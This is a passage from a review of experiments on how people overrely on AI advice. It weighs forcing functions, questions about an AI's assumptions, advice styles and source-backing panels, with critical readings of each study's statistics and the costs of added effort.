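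The researchers recruited the written-directions group later instead of assigning people to the two groups at random. Tracing directions through a maze also differs greatly from reading a dense paragraph. Still, this is the closest available evidence, and it suggests that harder output makes people less careful.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make themselves pause before settling on a diagnosis. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted them for AI.

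The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but it got the ingredient wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing functions required people to click to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

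| How people got the AI's help | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| With a forcing function | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly.

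Waiting could help, even though slow reading of a hard font doesn't, because the wait came before the AI's answer and people could use the time to form their own. A hard font slows people down when the answer is already in front of them.

People who found the task more difficult tended to do better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. This is only a correlation, but the hard font in the Moses experiments had a similar effect.

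### Questions about the AI's reasoning

None of the three designs in Buçinca's study asked people to consider why the AI might be wrong, although Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) say the study did this. Ghosh and colleagues tested something similar themselves.

They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, people saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final feedback, people did one of four things:

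- **Assumptions:** they chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed, either from a list or in their own words.
- **What if:** they chose the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- **Neither:** they clicked a button to proceed.

People who got the assumptions question overlooked the flaws least often, and those who got the what-if question overlooked them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = .008), but no other difference in overreliance was. Ghosh and colleagues say that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the result doesn't show that it did better than asking no question.

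Overall mental load didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = .39). People rated the assumptions question as less demanding than the two questions together. They found the two together more helpful than either question alone, but the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

A further analysis in the appendix adjusts for differences between people and tasks. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question and 52% with no question, the reverse of the order in the main results. The order of the tasks is reversed too, so the analysis most likely predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements. In that case, the assumptions question may have helped after all. But the appendix gives two p-values for this comparison, .002 and .33, and a correction for multiple comparisons can't explain such a large gap, so the comparison with no question is unresolved.

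The assumptions question might also have worked better simply because it gave readers specific information about the plan. GPT-4o had written possible assumptions for each step of each plan, and some of these may have pointed towards the flaw. The what-if questions came from a template.

A question is also of little use to someone who can't answer it. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true, with optional advice in one of eight styles. One claim was that Phil Knight founded ASICS. In the plain style, the advice would have been that he co-founded Nike, but in the questioning style it was a question about how Nike and ASICS were connected.

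People spent about 18 seconds longer on claims when the advice used the questioning style than when it used the plain one. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly (p = .57). Step-by-step explanations, which contained the facts people needed, took about 12 seconds longer than plain advice and raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points from its level before the advice. Each style had only five claims of its own, so some of the differences between styles may be differences between claims.

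Two smaller studies provide less evidence about errors. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) attached short critiques to an AI's suggestions for drawing up shortlists. They report that the critiques could prompt critical thinking, but the study had 24 participants and focused mainly on the experience of using the critiques. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) studied how much 47 people borrowed from AI suggestions. The suggestions contained no errors, so the study could not test whether people would accept wrong ones. They then had four people try a program that shows writers how much they have borrowed.

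None of these experiments measured persuasion. In one of Ghosh's tasks, people judged whether a persuasive essay was ready to use, not whether they agreed with it. The argument-strength test could show whether a question about assumptions helps people weigh an AI's arguments.

### Showing how well sources back a text

Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy, a panel beside the text that shows how many of its claims have supporting sources. They tested it on 81 people, who rated short summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely made up) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were fabricated, including one about a fictional "Hua Dynasty".

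| What people saw | Average rating of false summaries | Average rating of true summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Panel showing source backing | 3.93 | 8.08 |

The panel appears to work very well in this experiment, where the researchers set it to show strong backing for every true summary and none for any false one. The result shows that people will follow a reliable guide to the truth, but the real system isn't reliable.

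That system splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one and scores the sources it finds. It lowers the score if the AI gives contradictory answers when asked the same question several times. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another AI model had labelled false. The system would score a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is partly because many sources repeat popular misconceptions.

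Zhang and colleagues also say the top row of the table confirms the fluency trap, because people couldn't tell true from false without help. But every summary was well written, so the experiment can't show that good writing caused their mistakes. People who know little about Chinese history might have believed in the Hua Dynasty even if the summary had been badly written. A few participants did say they had judged the summaries by how well written they were.

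Even an accurate panel wouldn't necessarily make people read more carefully, because they can follow its cue without examining the text. The same habit would mislead them if the panel were less accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

Giving people sources they can check has worked better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with an AI's help. Sources made them rely less on the AI's wrong answers and more on its right ones, while explanations made them rely more on both.

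### What the effort costs

A single 30-second wait is trivial, but someone who consults an AI 40 times a day would spend 20 minutes waiting. Extra effort can also reduce accuracy. In the carbohydrate experiment, forcing functions helped a lot when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Working backwards from the averages gives an accuracy in those cases of about 67% with forcing functions and 72% without.

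This suggests a rough formula for the overall change in accuracy, in percentage points, where *e* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong:

*change = 19 × e − 5 × (1 − e)*

Accuracy rises by 1 point if the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, as it was in the experiment, but falls by about 4 points if it is wrong 5% of the time. The break-even error rate is about one in five. The loss of 5 points comes from rounded averages and could be noise, and catching one dangerous error may be worth several trivial mistakes. But the better AI gets, the harder it will be to justify slowing people down every time they use it.

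People also tend to dislike the effort. In the carbohydrate experiment, those who liked the AI system more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that judges its product by customer satisfaction might remove the features that help. Hard-to-read fonts also make people less motivated to read.

Added effort may also help some readers more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking hard, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. On the simpler task of picking the right ingredient, both groups benefited about equally.

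Making the text itself harder to read would probably be less fair. Faint print is worst for people with poor eyesight, and difficult wording is worst for people who read slowly or in a second language. Many of them may be using AI because it can put things plainly.
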